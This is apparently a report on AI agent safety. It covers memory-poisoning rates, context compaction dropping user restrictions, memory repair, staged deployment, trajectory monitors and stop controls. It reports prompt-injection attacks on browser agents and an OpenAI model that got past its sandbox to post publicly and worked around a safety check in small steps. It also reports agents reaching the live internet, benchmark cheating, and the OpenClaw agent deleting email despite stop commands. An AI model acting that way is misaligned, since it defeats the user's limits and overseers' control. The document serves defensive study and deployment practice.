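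The attack works only if the agent saves the entry and the entry then influences a later session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures these two steps separately, counting the second only in cases where the first succeeded. If an agent saves 80% of hostile entries and half of those affect a later session, the attack works 40% of the time.

Planting an entry in an agent's memory appears to be easy. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports success in 24 of 25 attempts with ChatGPT, 24 of 25 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 with Kimi K2.6. Whether the entry then affects the agent's behavior depends heavily on the later task. In separate tests of the full attack on tasks that required actions, it succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the setup, when the task was related to the entry, but in no more than 5% when it was unrelated. A tester who tries only unrelated tasks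 could easily conclude that a poisoned agent is safe.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss an agent's vulnerability to memory poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that scored 91% to 97% under normal conditions. Without defences, poisoning corrupted their behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases. Agents that stored text in intact chunks were the most vulnerable, while splitting the text into separate facts gave some protection. Poisoned entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user.

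Some earlier figures were higher still. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites a study that claimed to insert entries more than 95% of the time and succeed in over 70% of attacks on most datasets, but notes that the conditions were largely idealised. Researchers planted the entries themselves in all these cases, so the rates measure how vulnerable agents are, not how often they are attacked.

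### How compaction drops a user's restrictions

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent cleaning up an inbox needed the user's approval before deleting anything. The agent made no unauthorised deletions before its context was compacted into a summary, but did so afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary dropped the restriction in 75 sessions, and the agent made unauthorised deletions in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary kept it.

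A larger experiment, reported in *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), found much the same. Seven models were given a rule and later asked to do something that broke it. None broke it while the full conversation was in view, but after compaction replaced the conversation with a summary, they broke it 30% of the time. In a check on five of the models, the violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it did not. Compaction increased violations of company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, far more than violations of general norms like protecting personal data, which models tend to follow without a reminder.

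The model that writes the summary can matter more than the model that acts on it. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A company that switches to a cheaper summariser should therefore treat the switch as a change to the agent's safeguards. However, Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and allowing more words reduced the violations.

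Evidence from real work is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from its files, but an instruction to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation.

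Salle and colleagues also found that compacting earlier barely affected the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so a good score does not show that an agent still has its instructions. Losing a rule does not explain every violation, since on one software benchmark the agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction.

Chen fixed this by having the harness reinsert the rule after each compaction, which brought violations back to 0% and used about 47 tokens. In the inbox experiment, restating the restriction only reduced unauthorised deletions from 30% of sessions to 13%. Reinserting rules uses few enough tokens to do everywhere, but a permission on the delete tool is still a safer way to prevent unauthorised deletions.

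### A scratchpad that helped none of ten models

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested whether keeping notes outside the conversation helps an agent through a long task. They ran ten open-weight models in a ReAct loop, with and without a scratchpad whose contents the harness showed the model on every turn. The score was the share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance.

On tasks that would take a person at least half an hour, the scratchpad helped none of the models. Six did worse and four did about the same. Kimi K2.5 had the largest drop, from 0.85 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues think that writing notes used up steps and that the growing scratchpad took up context. The six-to-four split is approximate, since they counted a drop of 0.03 as neutral for DeepSeek V3 but as harmful for GLM-4.5 Air.

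This scratchpad lasted for only one run because every run began in a fresh workspace, so the study does not show whether memory across sessions helps. It also does not rule out that a better design would work. The Salesforce agent kept its notes in files of limited size and continued through 47 context resets. However, this was a single project reported by the people who built the system, with no comparison run without the notes.

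### Memory that survives a software rollback

Suppose an update in March makes the office assistant save guesses as facts. The company notices in April and reinstalls February's software. This stops the assistant from saving more guesses as facts, but the earlier ones are still in the database, and the restored version reads them at the start of each session.

Restoring February's memory as well would remove the guesses, along with everything useful the assistant had learned since. *ChronoMem* (2026) restores snapshots of the whole memory, but it also describes a narrower option in Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, which can return a single entry to an earlier version.

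An agent whose memory is restored to an earlier point may also lose its record of what it has done since. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that an agent restored to a point just before an irreversible action repeated the action in all ten trials, compared with none of ten trials without a restore. The company therefore needs a separate record of completed payments and sent messages, which the agent checks before acting.

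Backups also need protection from the agent. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) found that when an attack also destroyed the agent's backups, restoring from a backup worked only if it was kept in storage the agent could not reach.

### Removing one bad entry

Here is how a single false note could spread through the office assistant's memory in a week:

| Day | What happens | New copy of the false address |
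|---|---|---|
| Monday | An email claims that Harlow has a new billing address, and the assistant saves it | A note |
| Tuesday | A background process merges the note with Harlow's 30-day payment terms | A client summary |
| Wednesday | The assistant saves a set of steps for monthly invoicing | A saved procedure |
| Thursday | The assistant sends one invoice and drafts another | A sent email and a draft |

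On Friday Harlow asks why its invoice has not arrived. Deleting Monday's note would leave all the other copies in place. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a five-stage repair, which would work here as follows:

1. Use the logs to map which notes, plans and actions drew on which entries.
2. Follow the map forward from Monday's note to the summary, the procedure, the sent invoice and the draft.
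3. Check what has independent support. The payment terms also appear in a signed contract, so they can stay.
4. Plan the repair. The company takes the note out of use but keeps a copy for investigators, and removes the address from the summary and the procedure.
5. Rerun the affected work, in this case by drafting the second invoice again with the address from the contract.

These steps don't retract the invoice sent on Thursday, so someone has to deal with that directly. The company should also flag the original email, or the assistant may read it again and save the same note. Finally, a tester can open a new session and ask for Harlow's address and its payment terms. *MemSecBench* (2026) includes both kinds of check, because a repair can fail by leaving the bad entry or by destroying good ones.

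*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) emphasises that repairing an assistant's memory fixes only the copies that someone finds. If a user exported the memory to another product before a false address was corrected, that product still has the false address.

Automatic cleaning has had limited success. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 bad entries in a memory store and scored several recovery methods on a scale where doing nothing scores zero. Software that looks for suspicious text scored 0.036, because a plausible false fact does not look suspicious. Tracing sources and rolling back worked better. But every automatic method that spared the rest of the memory failed to remove a bad instruction embedded in a genuine fact from a trusted source, so *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

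### Comparing the controls

| Control | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Show which entries came from a bad email | Merging notes can strip the labels |
| Write permissions | Stop web pages, tools or other agents from adding entries | Also block useful facts from those sources |
| Expiry dates | Clear out facts that go stale | A hostile entry may act before it expires |
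| User inspection | Catches mistakes that only the user would recognise | Users may see only a summary, or never look |
| Versioned snapshots | Allow recovery when much of the memory is bad | Discard good entries made since the snapshot |
| Tests with aged memory | Find problems before release | Cover only a sample of possible histories |

Source labels are probably the best place to start, because write permissions and repairs both depend on them. Summaries must keep these labels, so a client summary should list the source of each fact. Ding and colleagues list this among the properties every memory system should preserve, along with deletions that carry through to derived copies. They found that research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it.

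Write permissions, which control what can be saved to an assistant's memory, seem underused in consumer products. An office assistant could save what its user says directly but hold anything from an email until the user confirms it. This would keep a false address in an email out of memory, provided the user checked it. To avoid a stream of prompts that people approve without reading, the assistant should ask only about entries that could affect payments, recipients or permissions.

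Deleting stored memories after a set period works for facts such as travel dates but is dangerous for restrictions. An instruction never to contact a former client, for example, should not lapse after 90 days.

To test an agent with aged memory, a developer could build several histories of about 50 sessions each. One might contain ordinary office work, another outdated facts, another a few planted false entries, and another notes written by the previous version of the product. The developer would run the same safety tests with each history and with an empty memory, including tasks closely related to the planted entries. If the agent does worse with an aged memory by more than its results vary between identical runs, the tests with an empty memory do not support releasing it with memory switched on.

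## Staged deployment of agent features

Tests with aged memory cover only a few of the histories that real users will create. Tests also miss many of the tasks, websites and attacks an agent will meet, so a developer learns a good deal about the agent only once people start using it. Staged deployment limits the damage in the meantime by widening access in steps, each of which depends on the results of the one before. OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps by publishing larger and larger models. The steps for an agent feature may keep the same model and instead change who uses the agent, what it can reach and how long it runs.

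### Four stages and their exit criteria

In an isolated test, the agent works in a sandbox with fake accounts, so its mistakes should not affect anyone. In limited internal use, a small group of the developer's staff gives it real work. Selected outside users try it next, and general availability then opens it to every customer. For its models, OpenAI emphasises containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against large-scale misuse after an external launch.

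A developer could set criteria such as these before the first test:

| Stage | What to measure | What permits the next stage | What sends the feature back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Unwanted actions per run; success rate of planted attacks; whether restrictions survive compaction | No serious failure at the full planned run length; the monitor and the stop control work in a drill | Any attempt to get past a restriction |
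| Limited internal use | Unwanted actions per run and per hour; share of planted failures that the monitor catches | Enough clean runs to meet a preset limit; a new test for every failure found | A serious failure that no existing test covers |
| Selected outside users | Success rate of new attacks; mistakes that users report; tasks that staff never tried | Attack success below a preset limit; few new kinds of failure | Real loss to a user or a third party; a serious action that the monitor missed |
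| General availability | Incident rates by task, permission and software version | Longer runs or wider permissions, each tried first with a small group | Incidents above the limit; an update that invalidates earlier evidence |

The developer should set numerical limits in advance, because a team that has spent months on a feature can usually find a reason to accept whatever rate it measures.

How many stages a feature goes back depends on what failed. If an outside user runs into a new kind of attack, the developer can add it to the isolated tests, fix the problem and resume the pilot. A serious action that the monitor missed is worse because it also casts doubt on the results from internal use, when the same thing may have happened unnoticed.

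### Why counting users is not enough

An agent that runs all night with permission to change a live database can do a lot of harm even if it has only ten users, while one that only drafts text may do very little with 10,000. More users bring more varied use, longer runs create more chances for error, and permissions determine how bad the worst result can be.

The office assistant could therefore move through steps like these:

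| Step | Who uses it | What it may do | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 staff | Read mail and draft replies | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 500 customers | Read mail and draft replies | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 20 staff | Also send mail to colleagues | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 20 staff | Also send mail to colleagues | 8 hours |
| 5 | 500 customers | Also send mail to colleagues | 30 minutes |

The 500 customers keep the drafting feature while staff test sending. Each time the assistant gains a permission or is allowed to run for longer, the new version starts with 20 people again. If the company introduced sending and overnight runs in the same week and the assistant began emailing the wrong people, the company would not know which feature to withdraw.

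Staged deployment is slower than a single launch, and a company with many features cannot test every combination. It can skip stages for changes that are easy to undo and reserve trials with small groups of users for features that let agents take irreversible actions or run for a long time.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described withdrawing an agent from limited internal use. The agent ran on a general-purpose model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During monitored use, staff saw behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured.

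Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After about an hour, the model got past the sandbox's restrictions and made a public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it.

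In another run, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. After a safety check blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the check in steps that could each look acceptable, though nobody would have approved the result. A control that judged one action at a time could miss this, but someone reading the whole run would have understood it, because the model stated its purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

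OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the observed failures into new tests, with runs closer in length to real use. It found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, and trained the model to keep following them. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and made it easier for users to see what the agent had done.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions than before and that the actions they missed were all low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

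This account comes only from OpenAI and gives neither a catch rate nor the number of replays. The model does not behave identically each time, so a replay may be uneventful for reasons unrelated to the safeguards. OpenAI also replayed situations where it already knew what had gone wrong, which is a weak test of how the safeguards handle unfamiliar failures. It also uses a fairly loose definition of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to end every process it was allowed to end on a machine, and failed only because the command timed out.

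In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the pause but thought it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news. He argued that a developer that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". Fixing each known failure may leave the underlying tendency in place, and it could then appear in a form that no test covers. This is a strong reason not to widen access quickly just because a system has passed a replay. The argument is weaker against staging itself, since without the internal stage OpenAI would have met these failures later and with more users.

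### Monitoring whole trajectories

OpenAI's July monitor checks the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations (its trajectory) during a run for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and later tuned it to interrupt less, which should limit approval fatigue.

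By October, after the Hugging Face incident and a September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, OpenAI had a larger monitoring system, which NDTV Profit describes in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers called activation probes read patterns in the model's internal activity and flag anything doubtful. A reviewer model then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that looks suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events, using transcripts from before and after compaction where available.

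OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through, which makes it possible to estimate what the probes miss. If the reviewer found three real problems in that sample, the probes probably missed about 60 in total.

OpenAI's internal use of Codex skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer at the end of every turn and at every compaction. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds can still take 180 actions between checks, so permissions have to block irreversible actions.

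OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, that was more than 30 hours before the agents breached the other company's systems. The system's speed is encouraging, but OpenAI again knew what it was looking for. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitor. Those are better tests of whether the system can catch something new.

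### Anthropic's browser pilot

Prompt injection is easier to measure than a long-running model's failures, because testers can write the attacks themselves. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, announced that 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan would try a browser extension that let Claude click buttons, fill in forms and move between pages for them. Anthropic's staff had already used early versions to manage calendars, draft emails and file expense reports.

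Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, Claude read an email stating that messages had to be deleted for security reasons and deleted the user's mail without asking. The new safeguards stopped that attack. They also reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as hidden form fields.

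These tests ran in an experimental autonomous mode, which was riskier than the pilot's normal settings. In the pilot, Anthropic limited permissions as well as users. By default, Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites and some other categories of site.

Willison, who had warned about the "lethal trifecta" two months earlier, called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. Attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt has an independent 11.2% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed about 70% of the time. That would rule out autonomous use by the public, but not a supervised pilot on low-risk sites. A bigger weakness of the pilot was that Anthropic set no numerical limit for expanding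 it, saying only that it wanted the rates "much closer to zero".

The extension has since reached every paid plan, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives newer figures. On the company's initial test, which dates from the pilot, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the additional safeguards. Anthropic retired that test, since it could no longer show improvement, and wrote a harder one using attacks from professional testers:

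| Model | Safeguards outside the model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Strongest available in November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% |

The probes warn Claude about suspicious web content, and the classifier works the same way as the one in Claude Code's auto mode. The percentages include only attacks that reached the model, because Claude sometimes doesn't open the page that contains the attack.

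The earlier success rate of 11.2% and the later rate of 0.3% are not directly comparable, because the attacks, models and grading all changed. The fall from 17.6% to 3.8% on the harder test is a fairer measure of how much the models themselves improved. Anthropic does not report how many attacks that test used, so outsiders cannot calculate how high the true rate could be when the measured rate is 0%.

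General availability gave Claude more autonomy as well as more users. Claude now acts without asking when the classifier judges an action safe, although users can switch this off and companies can restrict it to approved sites. Anthropic tested the classifier in this role, but if incidents rise, it will be harder to tell whether the larger audience or the greater autonomy caused the increase.

### From Operator to ChatGPT agent

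OpenAI launched its browser agent, Operator, in January 2025 as a research preview. At first only Pro subscribers in the United States could use it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that access was narrow because the outside testers who looked for weaknesses had to avoid causing real harm, so they might not have found the worst cases.

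Without safeguards, OpenAI's agent Operator made 13 errors in 100 typical tasks. The user could reverse eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as purchases, and estimates that this cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. In a test of 607 risky tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

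Other limits depended on the website. On email services, a "watch mode" paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Operator refused banking transactions, and a takeover mode let users type sensitive details into the page themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent did not collect or screenshot what they entered.

In 31 prompt-injection scenarios, safeguards in the model reduced Operator's susceptibility from 62% to 23%. A separate monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. OpenAI's account of its long-running model has no comparable figures, which a reader would need to judge whether restoring access was reasonable.

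OpenAI later replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* reports. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's browser with a research tool, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares how often the three versions behaved correctly:

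| Test of the model's behaviour | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT agent was better than Operator with o3 at ignoring stray instructions but worse in the other three tests, even though it had more tools and would reach more people. OpenAI partly compensated by restricting the scaffolding. It switched off memory so that attackers could not steal data from it, kept watch mode, and limited the terminal to downloading images and certain datasets. OpenAI said it might revisit each of these restrictions.

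OpenAI could launch the agent without enabling every permission at once, which is a sensible way to stage a feature. But removing a restriction later should count as a new step. For instance, turning memory on would expose stored data to an agent that had failed a third of the tests in which an attacker tried to make it fetch private information.

### What a clean pilot can show

A pilot may end with no serious failures at all, and the number of runs then determines how much that proves. Let p be the probability of a serious failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

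(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n.

If a pilot completes 1,000 runs without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the serious failure rate is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If customers then start a million runs, the pilot's result is compatible with anything from no serious failures to about 3,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a serious failure.

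Small tests provide much weaker evidence. ChatGPT agent passed all eight of OpenAI's tests on tasks with a high risk of exposing sensitive data, but with so few runs, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for such tasks is still 31%.

Some failures are rare in real use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of the model's completions (single outputs) during internal use, and that clearly dishonest behaviour by earlier versions appeared in less than 0.0002%. If the rate of attempts were 0.01%, a sample of 1,000 completions would contain none about 90% of the time, but a million completions would contain about 100. The rate per run is higher because each run includes many completions.

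Agent pilots rarely meet the assumptions behind 3/n. Suppose the 1,000 runs came from 20 employees with 50 runs each. If outcomes for the same employee have a correlation of only 0.1, the pilot provides about as much information as 170 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 1.8%.

The bound also depends on run length. If all 1,000 runs lasted half an hour, an eight-hour run is like 16 of them in a row, which raises the bound to about 4.7%. This assumes that the last half-hour is no riskier than the first, but OpenAI's finding about forgotten instructions suggests that it is.

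An average failure rate can also hide the risk of a rare but dangerous task. If 1% of the pilot's runs involved payments, the company has seen only ten payment runs, and the upper bound on their failure rate is 26%. A clean record also means only that nobody noticed a failure. If the monitor catches half of the serious failures, the upper bound on the true rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. Before relying on a clean record, a developer should plant failures to measure what share the monitor catches.

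The formula is not useful for predicting attacks, because attackers will repeat whatever works. It also holds only if the agent stayed the same throughout the pilot, so an update that matters for safety should restart the count. A clean pilot is good evidence against common failures in the kinds of work it covered. To guard against rare and severe failures, the developer has to rely on permissions that make the harm impossible or small.

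### Internal use as a release

One objection to this sequence is that limited internal use may be the most dangerous stage. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal models are often more capable than public ones and may lack their safety filters. They can also have access to training systems, security controls and their own weights, with little outside scrutiny. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before the public heard of it.

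OpenAI recognises the added risk. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that once a model enters internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that no single checkpoint can capture the combined risk when an AI system can call other systems, change the code they depend on and start new training runs. An office assistant used by staff cannot do these things, but it may still read confidential mail from customers who never agreed to join a trial.

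Anthropic's experience supports both the objection and the case for internal use. It used to let staff use a new model as soon as routine checks in training looked good. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour test before the model could work as an agent on internal systems. Teams ran about a dozen kinds of checks, including replaying a week of real coding requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic went ahead with internal use.

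The most worrying behaviours appeared only after the 24-hour test, during monitored internal use. Anthropic concluded that the test had not pressed the model hard enough in long runs. Its automated tester could not easily fake very long histories, many of the worst behaviours were rare, and the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work. Further testing in isolation would help, but the same problems would limit it, and if internal use were skipped, customers would be the first to encounter the failures.

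Internal use needs its own entry conditions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that this stage appeared to have no governance. Since then, according to Delaney and colleagues, laws in California and New York have required frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, though neither law sets a minimum standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

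Delaney and colleagues propose that developers write a safety case for any internal system that poses more risk than their public ones. If a change seriously undermines the case, the developer should send a regulator a comprehensive update within 14 days. Adding a single tool would not by itself bring a system under this rule, but a quarterly report would catch small changes that add up. Quarterly reporting is reasonable for a tool like a calculator, but if a tool gives the system access to the internet or customer data, the developer should review the change before any employee uses it.

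A company could also add a stage in which the agent receives real requests but the harness does not carry out its actions. Staff would compare the actions it proposes with those they would have allowed. This could reveal, for example, an attempt to email a stranger before the agent has permission to send anything. It cannot replace live use, because it would not show how the agent responds to the results of its actions. When live use begins, the agent should start with a few tools and short runs, and without access to the systems that monitor it.

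## Stopping an agent that is already running

Staged deployment limits how many agents are running when something goes wrong, but somebody still has to stop them. This can be hard because a stop button may end the model's loop while a subagent keeps deleting files or a scheduled job remains set to restart the agent overnight.

### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described struggling to stop her own agent. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. She had asked it to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered context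 compaction, during which, she says, the agent lost her instruction.

A screenshot that Willison reproduces shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, objecting at 6:01, telling it to stop at 6:02 and typing "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old email. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

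The evidence comes from Yue's own posts and screenshots, and nobody else seems to have examined the machine. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The agent's failure to stop is better supported than the extent of the damage, because a screenshot shows Yue's messages alongside the agent's commands. Her explanation that compaction dropped the instruction is plausible, given how often compaction did this in the inbox experiment described earlier.

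The screenshot does not show why her messages failed. A chat message normally goes to the model as more text. The harness may hold it until the current turn ends, and even if the model receives it promptly, its next output may be another deletion. A stop command should go to the harness, which can end the loop whatever the model produces. The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, but that promise gives no more protection than the earlier instruction, which the agent had already lost.

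### Where a stop can act

Yue's messages failed and killing the processes worked because they acted on different parts of the system. A company has six main places to intervene:

| Where the stop acts | Who can use it | How fast it works | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's interrupt | The person using the agent | Seconds, if it reaches the harness directly | A command already running; background subagents; scheduled jobs |
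| Session | Whoever controls the machine or hosted account | Seconds, once that person gets to it | Scheduled jobs; requests that other services have accepted |
| Agent's credentials | The administrator of the accounts it uses | Seconds, or until existing access expires | The loop itself; work on local files; any other login it has found |
| Tool server | The server's operator | At once for new requests | Queued actions; every other tool |
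| Model access | The model provider, or the customer who holds the key | At the next request to the model | Commands and scripts already running; queued actions |
| Whole fleet | The company that runs the agents | Seconds with a central switch, much longer without one | Agents missing from the company's records; actions already sent |

Stored memory survives all six, so an agent that stopped because of a bad note may read it again when it restarts.

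The user's interrupt is the quickest way to stop an ordinary mistake, but not every product has one. Staufer and colleagues found no way for a user to step in while Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent was working. An interrupt should also reach every subagent. In the earlier example of one request that produced 155 subagents, stopping only the parent would leave all 155 running.

Ending the session is more thorough, but a scheduled task can start the agent again. Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks for Cowork, its general-purpose agent, in February 2026, and they ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. According to Anthropic's note, which Willison quotes, Cowork would skip a task that came due at any other time, then run it automatically once the computer woke or the user reopened the app. Closing a laptop to prevent a bad overnight job would therefore only have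 postponed it. Willison also tried a new feature for controlling Claude Code remotely and found that after he restarted the program on his computer, existing sessions returned unexplained errors, which would leave a user unable to tell whether the agent had stopped.

Revoking an agent's credentials cuts off its access to the services that use them, even if nobody can find the machine it is running on. This may not take effect immediately, because many services issue temporary access tokens. If a token lasts an hour and the service does not check whether it has been revoked, the agent could keep using it until it expires. Each agent should also have its own account. If an office assistant shares a login with the accounts department, revoking that login will also lock out the staff.

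A tool server can block one function and leave the others working. The operator of a mail server could stop the assistant from sending messages while still letting it read them, which is useful if the company wants to know what the assistant was doing. Messages already in the outgoing queue will still go out unless someone clears them.

Cutting off the model prevents the agent from getting new instructions, but it doesn't stop a script the agent has already started. It can also affect many people. OpenAI's incident report *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* describes an accidental cutoff on October 2, 2025. A permissions error during internal data work gave all Enterprise and Edu workspaces overly restrictive settings, and some users lost Codex, agent mode and other features. The interruption lasted more than two hours for most of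 them, and access returned gradually. OpenAI also lists features that were unexpectedly on after someone had switched them off. A company that relies on such a setting as an emergency stop should check that the agent has lost access.

Stopping a running agent takes more than one control. If an assistant starts emailing strangers, the company running it should block sending first, since that prevents further harm while staff find what else is still active. They can then revoke its credentials, end its sessions and subagents, clear the mail queue and cancel its scheduled jobs.

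### Stop controls in current products

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index. They found none for four agents that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Watsonx and n8n also let businesses set up agents that start in response to events such as a new email and carry out the task with no person involved.

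The researchers used public information from up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products. The four agents may have undocumented stop controls, and some of the 20 documented controls may work badly. Still, someone trying to stop a runaway agent is unlikely to find a control that its maker hasn't described.

On some business platforms, the only option is to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager with one faulty invoicing agent would have to shut down customer support too, and might wait to be sure before doing so. For 12 of the 30 agents, the researchers found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit, so people may also be slow to learn that an agent needs stopping.

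### How much an agent does before it stops

The cost of a delay is easy to estimate. If an agent takes r actions a minute, and people need d minutes to detect a problem and s minutes to stop the agent, then:

actions before the stop = r × (d + s)

If an agent takes 40 actions a minute, and its owner needs five minutes to notice a problem and one more to stop it, the agent takes 240 actions in that time, and fifty such agents take 12,000.

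Faster detection helps more than faster stopping here because detection takes most of the time. Halving the detection time reduces the total for one agent from 240 to 140, while halving the stopping time reduces it only to 220.

The 12,000 figure is based on one switch stopping all 50 agents at once. If an operator has to stop them one by one, at 30 seconds each, the last agent keeps running for 25 minutes after the operator begins, and the group takes 35,500 actions in total. A company that runs many agents therefore needs a switch for all of them as well as one for each.

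The number of actions is only a rough guide to the damage. If each command deletes 20 emails, 240 commands could delete 4,800. Limiting the rate of dangerous actions reduces the damage even when detection is slow. If the harness lets the agent delete only two emails a minute, the agent can delete at most 12 in six minutes.

Real delays can be longer than six minutes. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited an error in the network's DNS settings, which control how a computer looks up internet addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. At the assumed 40 actions a minute, one agent would have taken up to 720 actions before the review began, and the run continued during the review.

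OpenAI's targets allow more time than that. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent taking 40 actions a minute could take 2,400 in that hour. The rule does at least make pausing the default when staff are unsure. A monitor that pauses the session automatically, like the one OpenAI described in July, would remove most of the delay.

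### Why halting at once can do harm

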